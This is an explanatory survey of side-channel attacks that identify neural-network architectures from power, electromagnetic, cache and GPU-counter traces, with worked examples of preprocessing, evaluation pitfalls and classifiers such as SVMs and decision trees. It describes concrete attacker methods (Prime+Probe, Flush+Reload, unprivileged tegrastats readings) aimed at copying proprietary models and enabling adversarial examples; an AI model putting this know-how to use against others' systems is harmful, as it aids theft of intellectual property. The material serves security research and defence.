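# Identifying neural network architectures from side-channel traces: how the classifiers work and how their accuracies compare

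## What the attacker measures and what the classifier must decide

A neural network is a program that passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the label "dog". Its architecture consists of the types, order, connections and sizes of those layers. Its parameters, mostly numbers called weights, are the values it learns during training. Running a trained network on new input, called inference, takes time, memory and electrical power in amounts that depend on the architecture. Someone who can measure these amounts may therefore be able to work out which architecture a device is running without opening the network's files. Researchers have demonstrated this since 2018, often using a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a new measurement to one of several categories.

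### Architectures and why their owners guard them

Most of this research concerns networks that recognise images. Their main building block is the convolution layer, which slides small grids of weights (kernels) over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The distance from one position to the next is the stride. Pooling layers shrink the intermediate results, and fully connected layers compute weighted sums over all their inputs at once. Activation functions between these layers are simple non-linear operations such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Kernel sizes, strides, the number of layers and the number of neurons (the units that each compute one weighted sum) are called hyperparameters. Many published designs exist in several sizes. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, for example, share a basic design but have 18 and 50 layers, so they count as two architectures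 in one architecture family.

Companies treat their networks as intellectual property. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists the engineering work, training costs and proprietary data that a competitor could save by copying one. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a systematisation of research on physical attacks, adds two practical motives. If a product uses a public design with publicly available weights, an attacker who identifies the design can download those weights and may have a working substitute. If the weights are private, the attacker needs the architecture before recovering them. Every weight-recovery method in the review either extracts the architecture first or assumes it is known.

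A substitute is useful for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a network to err. The attacker builds them against the substitute and relies on their also fooling the victim, which happens more often when the two networks are alike. *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues, 2022) measured the benefit on a victim from the DenseNet family. The attack cut the victim's accuracy from 83% to 51% when the attacker assumed the wrong family, and to 28% when the attacker assumed the right one. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), knowing the architecture improved the success rate of an adversarial attack by 50.4%. When a classifier picks from a list of published designs, its result is useful mostly for follow-up attacks like these, because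 the designs are already public. The attacker learns only which design a device runs, for example that a particular camera runs ResNet-50.

### Side channels and the access they require

A side channel is a physical or system-level by-product of computation, such as power draw or memory use, that reveals something about the computation. A trace is the series of measurements an attacker records while a network runs.

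A trace follows the architecture because a layer's dimensions determine how much computation it performs. With a stride of 1, a kernel of height *h* and width *w* fits into an image of height *H* and width *W* at *C* = (*H* − *h* + 1)(*W* − *w* + 1) positions. Each position requires *h* × *w* multiplications, so the layer performs *M* = *h* × *w* × *C* multiplications. A larger *M* generally means a longer stretch of trace or higher power consumption. Kernels with different shapes can require nearly the same number of multiplications. On a 224 × 224 image, a 1 × 4 kernel needs 198,016 and a 2 × 2 kernel 198,916. Horváth and colleagues recorded both on a commercial accelerator chip and found the traces hard to distinguish at first glance, apart from a slight difference in timing. They also compared a 3 × 4 with a 4 × 3 kernel on a square image, where *C* and *M* are exactly equal. They could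 still tell the electromagnetic traces apart, so a trace contains information beyond the amount of computation, though this extra information may be slight.

What an attacker can record depends on their access. Physical access allows the finest measurements. Switching transistors draw current, and moving charge creates a magnetic field, so a probe near the chip or its power supply picks up the chip's activity. The equipment can be cheap; Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a $3 induction sensor on the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU). The difficulty is getting close enough to the device, which is easier with a camera or a portable medical scanner than with a server in a data centre.

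An attacker who can run a program on the victim's machine, as often happens when cloud customers share a computer, can exploit shared hardware instead. One target is the cache, a small, fast memory that several programs use in turn. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, lets the victim run, and then measures how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means the victim has used that part of the cache and displaced the data. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack of this type, Cache Telepathy, which followed the victim's matrix multiplications and reduced the number of candidate architectures for the network VGG-16 from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16. An attacker can use a GPU's counters and profiling tools in a similar way. *InferNet* (2023) identifies architectures from aggregate records of GPU function calls and memory events, combined with system-level metrics.

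The least demanding attacks use statistics that the operating system offers to any program. Patwari and colleagues worked with NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in GPU. The boards' tegrastats tool reports memory use and processor load without administrator rights. Because a Jetson's CPU and GPU share main memory, the memory figure includes the GPU's use. Another such statistic is clock frequency, which modern processors raise and lower as demand changes. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024), which does not study neural networks, reports that ordinary Linux programs can read each core's frequency, with a new value about every 10 milliseconds. Malan, Peluso and colleagues (2023) used frequency traces to recognize neural networks in *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference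 Services*.

An attacker can measure a physical quantity without physical access to the device. Some processors have built-in power sensors that software can read, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) calls hardware attacks run from software in this way "remote attacks". *DeepTheft* (2023) recovers architectures from power and CPU frequency without physical proximity, and *Energon* (2025) does so from GPU power and temperature with an ordinary user's privileges. These software readings have lower resolution than measurements taken with a physical probe. Horváth and colleagues' electromagnetic trace of a single convolution layer has millions of samples, whereas a layer that takes one millisecond may not get a frequency reading of its own.

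### Reading a signal directly

An attacker with a clear enough signal does not need a trained classifier. In simple power analysis, a person looks at one or a few traces and recognises the operations by their shape. Differential and correlation power analysis instead analyse many traces statistically to test guesses about the numbers the chip is processing.

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018; conference version *CSI NN*, USENIX Security 2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used both approaches in one of the first attacks of this kind. Their targets were multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of fully connected layers, running on simple microcontrollers. They opened the package of an 8-bit chip and held an electromagnetic probe close to it. In the trace of a network with one hidden layer, multiplications and activation functions looked so different that the researchers could count the layer's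 six neurons by eye. Over 2,000 measurements of each activation function, ReLU averaged 6 microseconds, softmax 814, sigmoid 189 and tanh 185. Sigmoid and tanh had similar averages, but their durations varied with the input in different patterns.

Batina and colleagues recovered the weights by exploiting the way the chip's emission rises with the number of 1-bits in the value it is moving. The attacker feeds in known inputs, guesses a weight, computes the product for each input and counts the 1-bits in the result. The guess whose counts correlate best with the measurements is probably right. They used the same test to find the boundaries between layers, which they could not place confidently by eye. A neuron's multiplications should correlate with the network's inputs if it belongs to the first hidden layer, and with the outputs of already recovered neurons if it belongs to the next.

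This sort of analysis has a great advantage over a classifier in that it needs no list of candidate networks, but it does need a signal in which single operations stand out. GPUs and FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) perform many operations in parallel, and Horváth and colleagues observe that counting layers in traces from these chips is often impossible. Weights are even harder to recover than layer counts. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who sees the leakage without noise. This attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover an AES cipher key, but 20,000 to obtain a working approximation of the 11-layer network VGG-11, and even 200,000 are not enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. Exact recovery of all the weights of a realistic network therefore remains an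 open problem, although several groups have extracted architectures from real devices.

### The profiled attack

A trained classifier relies on example traces instead of an analyst's understanding of the hardware. Before the attack, the attacker chooses a set of candidate networks and installs them on a device of the same type as the victim's. They run each candidate many times, record a trace of each run, and label it with the network that was running. They then prepare the traces for the classifier, using either the full series or a few summary features such as its mean and maximum. They train the classifier on most of the traces and test it on the rest. During the attack, they record a trace from the victim network and prepare it in the same way. The classifier computes a score for each candidate and predicts the one with the highest score.

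Security researchers call this a profiled attack, or a template attack, and used it against ciphers long before anyone tried it on neural networks. In the strict form that Méndez Real and Salvador describe, the attacker has an exact copy of the victim's system and full control over its inputs during profiling. Horváth and colleagues also assume that every attacker has an identical device for profiling. This assumption is modest for a board on general sale, since the attacker can buy a second one, but much stronger for a custom chip.

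The same procedure can also identify a single property of a network instead of the whole network. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that estimated the number of neurons from features of a power trace using random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. Patwari and colleagues also used a random forest, but to identify the network's family. They trained it on traces from twelve image networks in eight families. It identified the family with 99% accuracy on new traces from those twelve networks and 87.2% accuracy on unseen variants, which are other networks from the same families.

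Results like these assume a closed world, in which the victim's architecture, or at least its family, is among the attacker's training classes. A classifier trained on eight families would assign a trace from any other design to one of the eight, perhaps with a high score, unless the attacker had added a way to reject unfamiliar traces. Horváth and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable in most cases, because products tend to use common designs rather than custom ones. But they warn that profiling may fail when a network contains a new type of module that the attacker could not profile.

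The lists of candidates also become outdated. The physical attacks that Horváth and colleagues reviewed in 2024 covered only multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and binarised networks, whose weights take only two values. In 2025 Mohammadi and colleagues still described transformers, the design behind large language models, as largely unexplored. *Energon*, which their survey cites, is one exception and reports family identification above 89% on average for transformers that process language or images. The high scores in the earlier studies come from image networks of roughly 2015 to 2020, so they are weak evidence of how well the same classifiers would tell one language model from another.

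### Exact architecture, family or layer sequence

Attacks called architecture extraction can produce quite different outputs. The table shows what correct outputs would look like for a ResNet-50 victim.

| Target | Correct output | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | ResNet-50 | Share of traces with the right network |
| Architecture family | ResNet | Share of traces with the right family |
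| Layer sequence | Convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, and so on to the last layer | Share of correct layers, or edit distance (the number of corrections that would repair the sequence) |

In architecture identification, the classifier chooses an exact architecture or a family from a fixed list. *InferNet* does both. It distinguishes the Inception family from the language model BERT, and InceptionV1 from InceptionV3. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* treats layer-sequence recovery as a problem akin to speech recognition, which converts a continuous signal into a string of discrete symbols. This type of attack also relies on a fixed list, but the list contains layer types rather than whole networks, so the attack can in principle reconstruct an unpublished network made of those layer types.

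Scores for these targets are not directly comparable. If a classifier names the exact network in 70% of cases and always confuses networks within the same family, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, its accuracy by family is 100%. Accuracy per layer can also be much higher than accuracy on the whole sequence. If a method labels each layer correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all of a 50-layer sequence right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 152 layers it is about 22%. Real errors are seldom independent, and design rules can help correct some of them, but labelling 99% of layers correctly is still very different from identifying 99% of networks correctly.

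Even within one study, accuracy can depend on what the classifier has to identify. *Energon* reports over 89% accuracy for transformer families and 100% for hyperparameters, but the sets of possible answers differed, so these figures do not show that a transformer's details are easier to identify than its family. *InferNet*'s reported 100% also cannot be ranked above the 99% reported by Patwari and colleagues, because the two attacks read different signals and distinguish different sets of networks.

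### Accuracy and its companions

Accuracy is the share of test traces that the classifier identifies correctly. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. With *k* equally common classes, chance is 1/*k*. An accuracy of 80% is therefore a moderate result with two classes, where chance is 50%, and a much better one with twelve, where chance is 8.3%. The formula (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) adjusts for this by giving the classifier's improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement. The result is 60% for two classes and 78% for twelve. The correction is rough because the difficulty also depends on which classes they are. For example, twelve networks of very different sizes may be easier to separate than two neighbouring members of one family.

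Top-2 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the two with the highest scores. It suits an attacker who can try two candidates, but it is more lenient. Its chance level is 2/*k*, and with only two classes it is always 100%.

A confusion matrix shows which classes a classifier mistakes for one another. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell holds the number of traces with that combination, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal. Horváth and colleagues published one for a related task, in which a classifier had to determine from electromagnetic traces which handwritten digit a network was processing. It classified 886 of 1,000 test traces correctly, an accuracy of 88.6%. Accuracy varied by digit, with 125 of 127 ones correct but only 70 of 89 fives. Most of the misread fives were classified as eights or threes. In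 a matrix for architectures, similar clusters of errors would show whether the classifier confuses unrelated networks or only closely related ones.

Macro-F1 addresses another weakness of accuracy, which can be high even when a classifier does badly on rare classes. For each class, precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's traces that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, regardless of how many traces each has. In the digit matrix, where the classes are of similar size, macro-F1 is 0.88, almost the same as the accuracy. The two can differ widely when class sizes are uneven. Suppose a test set holds 90 ResNet traces and 10 AlexNet traces, and a classifier labels everything ResNet. Its accuracy is 90%, but its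 F1 is 0.95 for ResNet and zero for AlexNet, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47. This problem arises easily in family-level studies because some families have many published variants and others have just one. For example, the training networks of Patwari and colleagues included three ResNets and one AlexNet.

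## How a trace becomes input for a classifier

Most classifiers take a fixed number of inputs and compare traces position by position. Raw recordings seldom suit this because they start at slightly different moments, vary in length with the network's running time, and contain noise from whatever else the device is doing. The attacker therefore preprocesses every trace before training, and each step removes some information along with the noise.

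A small shift in timing can make a classifier choose the wrong network. Suppose three networks leave the traces A = 1, 3, 3, 1, 1; B = 1, 2, 2, 2, 1; and C = 3, 1, 1, 3, 1. The attacker records a new trace, Q = 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, which comes from the same network as A, but the activity begins one sample later. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives Q the label of the closest training trace, here by squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences at each position. The distance from Q to A is 0² + 2² + 0² + 2² + 0² = 8. The distance to C is also 8, but the distance to B is only 3, because squaring gives B's three differences of 1 little weight compared with A's two differences of 2. The classifier therefore wrongly chooses B.

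### Sampling, cutting and equal lengths

The sampling rate is the number of measurements taken per second. At a rate of *f*, a trace can represent patterns that repeat up to *f*/2 times per second. Faster patterns are lost or show up as false slower ones. *Deep Neural Exposure* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2021) recorded GPU power 100 times per second. *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) sampled the power of a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, 400 times per second, which was enough to show the network AlexNet processing 24 images as 24 separate peaks. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) took a billion electromagnetic samples per second from a Jetson Nano whose GPU cores ran at 76 MHz, or about 13 samples per clock cycle. A higher rate keeps more detail, but it also makes traces longer and gives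 the classifier more noise to fit.

The next step is to extract the part of the recording that contains the network's activity. Horváth and colleagues programmed a pin on the board to signal the start of each inference. Such a signal would solve the problem with Q. If the attacker drops Q's first sample, the remaining 1, 3, 3, 1 matches the first four samples of A exactly, while the distances to B and C are 3 and 16.

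A real attacker often has no such signal. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) attacked an FPGA accelerator that processes a stream of images, to identify its settings (number format and degree of parallelism) rather than the network. They discarded the first 258,000 samples, during which the accelerator was still filling up, and kept the next 129,000, which is long enough for the slowest stage of the slowest configuration. Faster configurations repeat their pattern more often within this window, so it preserves the rate of repetition but not the total running time.

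An attacker who does not know where in a trace the activity occurs can slide a window along the whole trace. *A Deep-Learning Technique to Locate Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces* (2024) does this to find the start of an encryption. A trace of *L* samples yields ⌊(*L* − *N*)/*s*⌋ + 1 windows of *N* samples at a step of *s*, and the classifier scores each one. Small steps locate an event precisely but produce many nearly identical windows. Short windows also leave out patterns that span distant parts of the trace, such as how often a block of layers recurs.

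Whole-run traces of different networks still differ in length. Cutting them all to the length of the shortest discards the last layers of the slower networks. Padding the shorter ones with a constant, such as zero or the idle level, keeps every sample, and the amount of padding preserves the running time. Resampling stretches or squeezes all traces to the same number of samples, which keeps their general shape but removes their duration. If one network produces the trace 1, 3, 1 and another produces 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 1, keeping every second sample of the longer trace makes the two identical. Losing the duration can make similar networks hard to distinguish. On the Jetson Nano, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 produced very similar patterns, and execution time identified each one. The same was true of the EfficientNet family.

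### Normalisation and averaging

Min-max normalisation replaces each value *x* with (*x* − min) / (max − min), so the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest 1. Z-score normalisation uses (*x* − mean) / standard deviation, giving the values a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both preserve the shape of a trace, but they remove its absolute level if these constants are computed separately for each trace instead of once for the whole training set.

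If the attacker computes the constants separately for each trace, all traces end up on the same scale. Min-max normalisation then turns A into 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, B into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and Q into 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. This removes B's lower peak, the clearest sign that B does not match Q, and B is still the nearest neighbour. The attacker can instead use one set of constants for all traces, so that a trace with higher power than the others stays higher. *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks* (2024), a paper on ciphers, does this by computing a single mean and standard deviation over every time step of every trace.

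A trace's absolute level is worth keeping only if it comes from the network rather than the surroundings. In Arefin and Serwadda's raw power readings, the ten networks differed slightly in median power and more clearly in spread. *InferNet* measured an average of 27.9 watts for the image network GoogLeNet and 34.5 watts for the language model RoBERTa. But such readings also vary with operating conditions. A random forest that *InferNet* trained only on system signals, such as clock speed, temperature and power, identified 100% of its training profiles but 61.3% of the test profiles. That is far above chance for 60 networks, so the signals carry information about the architecture, but the classifier had also learned much that was specific to the training profiles. Lomet and colleagues subtracted each trace's mean, leaving its scale unchanged, because their sensor's automatic calibration shifted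 the readings.

Normalisation also helps when the inputs have different units. In *InferNet*'s profile of GoogLeNet, one GPU function has 28,307 calls with an average duration of 0.78 microseconds. Without rescaling, differences in the number of calls would outweigh differences in duration in any distance calculation. *InferNet* applies z-score and then min-max normalisation to each feature. If both use the same data, the z-score is redundant, because min-max normalisation gives the same result without it. Min-max normalisation is also sensitive to outliers. If ordinary values lie between 1 and 3 and one faulty reading is 21, all the ordinary values end up between 0 and 0.1.

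Averaging repeated runs reduces noise. If the noise is random and independent between runs, averaging *n* runs divides its standard deviation by √*n*, so four runs halve it. Lomet and colleagues could not choose the accelerator's inputs, so they averaged four traces with different random images. The accuracy of their nearest-neighbour classifier rose from 91.84% to 96.78%. Averaging over different images also reduces variation that depends on the image, which makes the configuration easier to identify but the inputs harder to recover.

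However, the runs must be aligned. The average of A and Q, two runs of the same network, is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. Its squared distance is 2 from A but only 1 from B, so averaging has made a correct identification less likely. Averaging neighbouring samples within one trace avoids this problem. Before inspecting their traces, Horváth and colleagues averaged the absolute values of their measurements over one-microsecond windows of 1,000 samples. They used absolute values because electromagnetic readings swing between positive and negative and would otherwise largely cancel out. Averaging within a trace keeps the slow rise and fall of activity but removes the detail of individual clock cycles.

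### Principal component analysis

A trace may still have many thousands of samples. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces them with a few weighted sums, called components. It subtracts the average training trace from each trace, then finds the weights, scaled to unit length, that give the sum with the largest variance across the training traces. This sum is the first component. Each later component is the sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. Lomet and colleagues reduced each trace from 129,000 samples to 12 components for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 40 for a random forest.

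PCA keeps the largest differences between traces and ignores the labels, so it can discard a small difference that separates two networks and keep a large one caused by a change in temperature. It also doesn't correct timing errors. Two components reproduce A, B and C exactly, but measured in those components, the squared distance from Q is 5.33 to A, 0.33 to B and 5.33 to C, so B, the wrong answer, is now the closest by a wider margin. The second and third samples are equal in every training trace, so PCA always gives them the same weight and in effect adds them together, which makes Q's 1 and 3 look the same as B's 2 and 2.

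### Four ways to represent a run

The steps so far treat the input as a raw series, which keeps the order and timing of the measurements. A raw series is sensitive to shifts, which methods such as dynamic time warping and shapelets address. The other common representations lose some of the detail but are more stable.

Summary features are numbers computed from the whole trace. Xiang and colleagues use the mean, median and standard deviation of the power. Their networks take different times to process an image, so the traces have different numbers of samples, but each trace still yields three inputs. In the example, Q, A and C each have a mean of 1.8 and a maximum of 3, while B has a mean of 1.6 and a maximum of 2. These two features rule out B, which the Euclidean distance had chosen, but cannot separate A from C. The median and standard deviation would not help, because A and C contain the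 same values in a different order.

Some summary features do depend on order. Arefin and Serwadda include the sum of absolute changes, which adds up the size of every step from one sample to the next. The sum is 4 for A and Q, 2 for B and 6 for C, so here this one number is enough to identify the right network despite the shift.

| Trace | Samples | Squared distance from Q | Mean | Maximum | Sum of absolute changes | Rises and falls |
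|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1, 1, 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 3 | 4 | Rise, fall |
| A | 1, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 3 | 4 | Rise, fall |
| B | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | Rise, fall |
| C | 3, 1, 1, 3, 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 3 | 6 | Fall, rise, fall |

Aggregate counters also discard time order, but they record which operations took place. For each GPU function, *InferNet* collects the number of calls and the total, average, minimum and maximum duration over ten inferences. The order and timing of these calls vary between runs because of scheduling, competition for resources and changes in clock speed, but totals and averages smooth out much of this variation. These aggregates can still distinguish closely related architectures. For example, GoogLeNet, the first version of the Inception design, spends 31.87% of its GPU time in one type of convolution function, whereas InceptionV3 spends 39.36%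 in functions based on the Fourier transform. Many functions appear only in some networks, which leaves gaps in the data. *InferNet* fills each gap with the feature's mean. Because this alone would make a network that never calls a function look like one with average use of it, *InferNet* also adds a column that records whether the function was present.

A sequence of events keeps the order but may drop the exact timing and level. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* uses memory addresses and transfers over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) obtains events from the cache with Flush+Reload. The attacker removes a piece of shared code from the cache and later checks whether it is back, which would mean the victim has used it. Event sequences vary in length, so they need a classifier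 that can read them step by step. If the attacker records only the rises and falls in the example, Q matches both A and B, but not C. The mean and maximum had ruled out B, so the two representations together leave only A.

### Fitting the preparation on training data alone

Many of these steps depend on constants that the attacker computes from data, such as a minimum and maximum, the weights for PCA or a list of the most useful features. If a study's test traces contribute to these constants, the test is no longer independent of the training. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, and it can make the accuracy look higher than an attacker would achieve. Studies can avoid it by splitting the data first, computing the constants from the training part and applying them unchanged to the test part, as *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026)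 explains. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) applies the same rule to cleaning data and filling gaps.

Suppose the training values lie between 1 and 3 and a test trace reaches 5. With constants from the training data, min-max normalisation turns the 5 into 2, outside the range of 0 to 1 on which the classifier was trained. If the researcher includes the test trace when computing the constants, the 5 becomes 1 and the training values shrink to between 0 and 0.5. The classifier is then trained on data scaled using a trace that the attacker would not yet have recorded. An attacker could recompute the constants and retrain the classifier after capturing the victim's trace, but would have traces from only one victim, whereas a study's test set usually covers all the candidate architectures.

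Feature selection is riskier because it normally uses the labels. If there are ten traces from two networks and 10,000 features that are random coin flips, about ten features will match all ten labels by chance (10,000/2¹⁰). A researcher who selects features before setting two traces aside for testing will find those ten and report perfect accuracy. If the researcher instead selects features using only the eight training traces, about 39 will match, and these will be right about half the time on the test traces, which is the correct result for random features. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) suggests also testing the procedure on randomly assigned labels. If it scores above chance, its feature selection may have leaked information from the test traces.

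In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the size of such effects on 2,047 ordinary tabular datasets with two classes, using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Normalising on the full dataset changed AUC by 0.000, and PCA changed it by 0.001. Feature selection added 0.018 on average on datasets with more than one feature per ten rows. Its effect can differ greatly between datasets. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), leaked feature selection added about 5 percentage points of AUC on two datasets and almost nothing on a third.

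Leakage of test data through normalisation and PCA had a tiny effect in Roth's experiments, but it may not be harmless in side-channel work. Roth attributes the tiny effect to a bias that grows with the number of features per row, and the median dataset had 18 features and 1,901 rows. Lomet and colleagues had 129,000 samples per trace and 5,120 training traces, or about 25 features per row. They fitted PCA on the training traces alone, so their result avoids this leakage. They also compared PCA with features from the tsfresh library, which they extracted from the full dataset before selecting the best ten. If that selection used test labels, it favoured tsfresh, but PCA still did better. Their algorithm returns the classifier configuration with the best test accuracy, which may have raised their own scores. In Roth's experiments, choosing the best of ten configurations on the test data added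 0.040 to AUC.

*InferNet* describes filling missing values with means "across the dataset" and selecting features before it describes the train-test split, so it is unclear whether test profiles influenced these steps. However, feature selection cannot explain its best result, because a random forest also reached 100% with all 849 features.

Copies that appear in both the training and test sets can distort results more than a leaked mean. Roth found that duplicated rows inflated AUC by more than 0.07 in extreme cases, with the largest effects in classifiers that memorise individual examples. In side-channel data, near-copies arise when a researcher cuts overlapping windows from one recording, or averages the same run into several traces, and then splits the results at random. Splitting by recording prevents this. Horváth and colleagues went further and split by model. For each of 15 architectures,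 they created five models with different random weights for training and validation, and three more for testing, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising the traces of particular weights.

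## Support vector machines, decision trees and random forests

Once the attacker reduces every trace to the same list of features, such as the mean and standard deviation of the power, each trace is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A classifier divides this space into regions and assigns each region to a network. The classical methods differ in the shapes these regions can have and in how many traces they need to place the boundaries. They use the order of the measurements only if a feature encodes it.

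### Logistic regression and nearest neighbours

Logistic regression is the usual linear baseline. It gives each candidate network *k* a score, *s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *x* + *b*ₖ, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. It converts the scores into probabilities with P(*k*) = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The boundary between two networks is where their scores are equal, which is a straight line with two features and a flat plane with three. Logistic regression therefore fails when one network's traces lie between two groups of another's.

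A nearest-neighbour classifier has no such limit. It can use the label of the single closest training trace or the most common label among the *k* closest. With *k* = 1, one odd training trace can cause errors around it, while a larger *k* smooths the boundary. The method's weakness is its reliance on distance. Even after rescaling, a feature unrelated to the architecture adds noise to every distance, and ten nearly identical features count the same difference ten times.

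### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training traces. Suppose two traces from network A have mean powers of 2.0 and 2.2 watts, and two from network B have mean powers of 2.8 and 3.0 watts. Any threshold between 2.2 and 2.8 would separate them. The SVM chooses the midpoint, 2.5, and the 0.6-watt gap around it is the margin. Only the traces at 2.2 and 2.8, called the support vectors, determine the threshold, so it would not change if the trace at 2.0 moved to 1.5.

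With several features, the boundary is the set of points where *w* · *x* + *b* = 0. If the scale of *w* is fixed so that the nearest traces score +1 and −1, the margin is 2/‖*w*‖, so the widest margin comes from the smallest ‖*w*‖. Real traces overlap, so training minimises ½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ ξᵢ, where ξᵢ measures how far trace *i* lies on the wrong side of its class's edge of the margin. Raising *C* makes the boundary follow the training traces more closely, with a narrower margin and less tolerance for errors.

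A kernel lets an SVM draw curved boundaries. Suppose network A's traces average either 2.0 or 3.0 watts and network B's average 2.5. No single threshold separates them, but a second feature, (*x* − 2.5)², is 0.25 for A and 0 for B, so a threshold of 0.125 on this feature works. Computing many such features would be slow, but the SVM's calculations use traces only through dot products between pairs of them. The SVM can therefore replace each dot product with a kernel, a function that gives the value the product would have if the extra features were included. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(*x*, *z*) = exp(−γ‖*x* − *z*‖²), which is close to 1 for similar traces and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. A new trace's score is a weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors.

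An SVM separates two classes, so an attacker with more than two candidate networks has to combine several SVMs. One-versus-one trains an SVM for each pair of networks and picks the network with the most votes. For *k* networks, this takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 SVMs, which is 15 for six networks and 630 for 36. One-versus-rest trains one SVM per network to distinguish it from all the others, then picks the network whose SVM gives the highest score.

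Xiang and colleagues used an SVM to identify six image networks on a Raspberry Pi: AlexNet, InceptionV3, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, MobileNetV1 and MobileNetV2. Each example had three features: the mean, median and standard deviation of the power while the network processed five images. They randomly assigned four fifths of the examples to training and the rest to testing. The average accuracy was 96.50%, compared with 16.7% for chance. They do not report the number of examples, the kernel, or whether examples from one recording could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

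They then added three modified versions of each network, with different final layers or, for the ResNets, a different distribution of blocks between stages. Accuracy with the same six labels was 95.17%. Because the training data also included the modified versions, this result shows that one label can cover several similar networks but does not measure accuracy on unseen variants. In a harder test, they made four versions each of four networks by setting different shares of the weights to zero. The SVM identified the exact version in 75.88% of cases and the architecture in more than 95%, so most of its errors were choosing the wrong version of the right network.

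Xiang and colleagues attribute these results to the number of operations in each layer, which their model converts into power consumption. But an operation count predicts total energy more directly than average power, since a network with twice as many operations may draw the same power for twice as long. None of the three features includes the running time. The SVM more likely distinguishes the networks by how heavily each one loads the processor and how much that load fluctuates.

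### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds a label. Training finds the test that best separates the labels across all the traces, then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. A common measure of how mixed a group is comes from its entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the group's traces that belong to network *i*. A group with only one network has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with four equally common networks has 2 bits. The best test has the largest information gain, which is the entropy before the split minus the size-weighted average entropy of the two groups after it.

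Layer counts make this easy to calculate. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, obtained such counts with Flush+Reload by watching the functions that the software library TensorFlow calls for each type of layer. These are their average counts from single inferences of four networks:

| Network | Convolution | Fully connected | ReLU | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
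| VGG-16 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 0.1 |
| VGG-19 | 16.2 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 1.0 | 48.9 | 1.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 125.4 | 1.0 | 119.7 | 3.2 |

Suppose the training set has equally many traces from each network and every trace is close to its network's average. A threshold of 33 ReLU layers separates the two VGGs from the other two networks. Each group then has an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 2 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 1 bit. A threshold of 16.5 would isolate VGG-16 and leave the other three networks together, for a gain of 2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × log₂ 3) = 0.81 bits. Training therefore selects 33 over 16.5 for the first split. A threshold of 16.5 then separates the two VGGs, and a threshold of 84 separates the other two networks, which completes the tree. Splitting first on the number of fully connected layers would also gain 1 bit, but that feature cannot distinguish VGG-16 from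 VGG-19.

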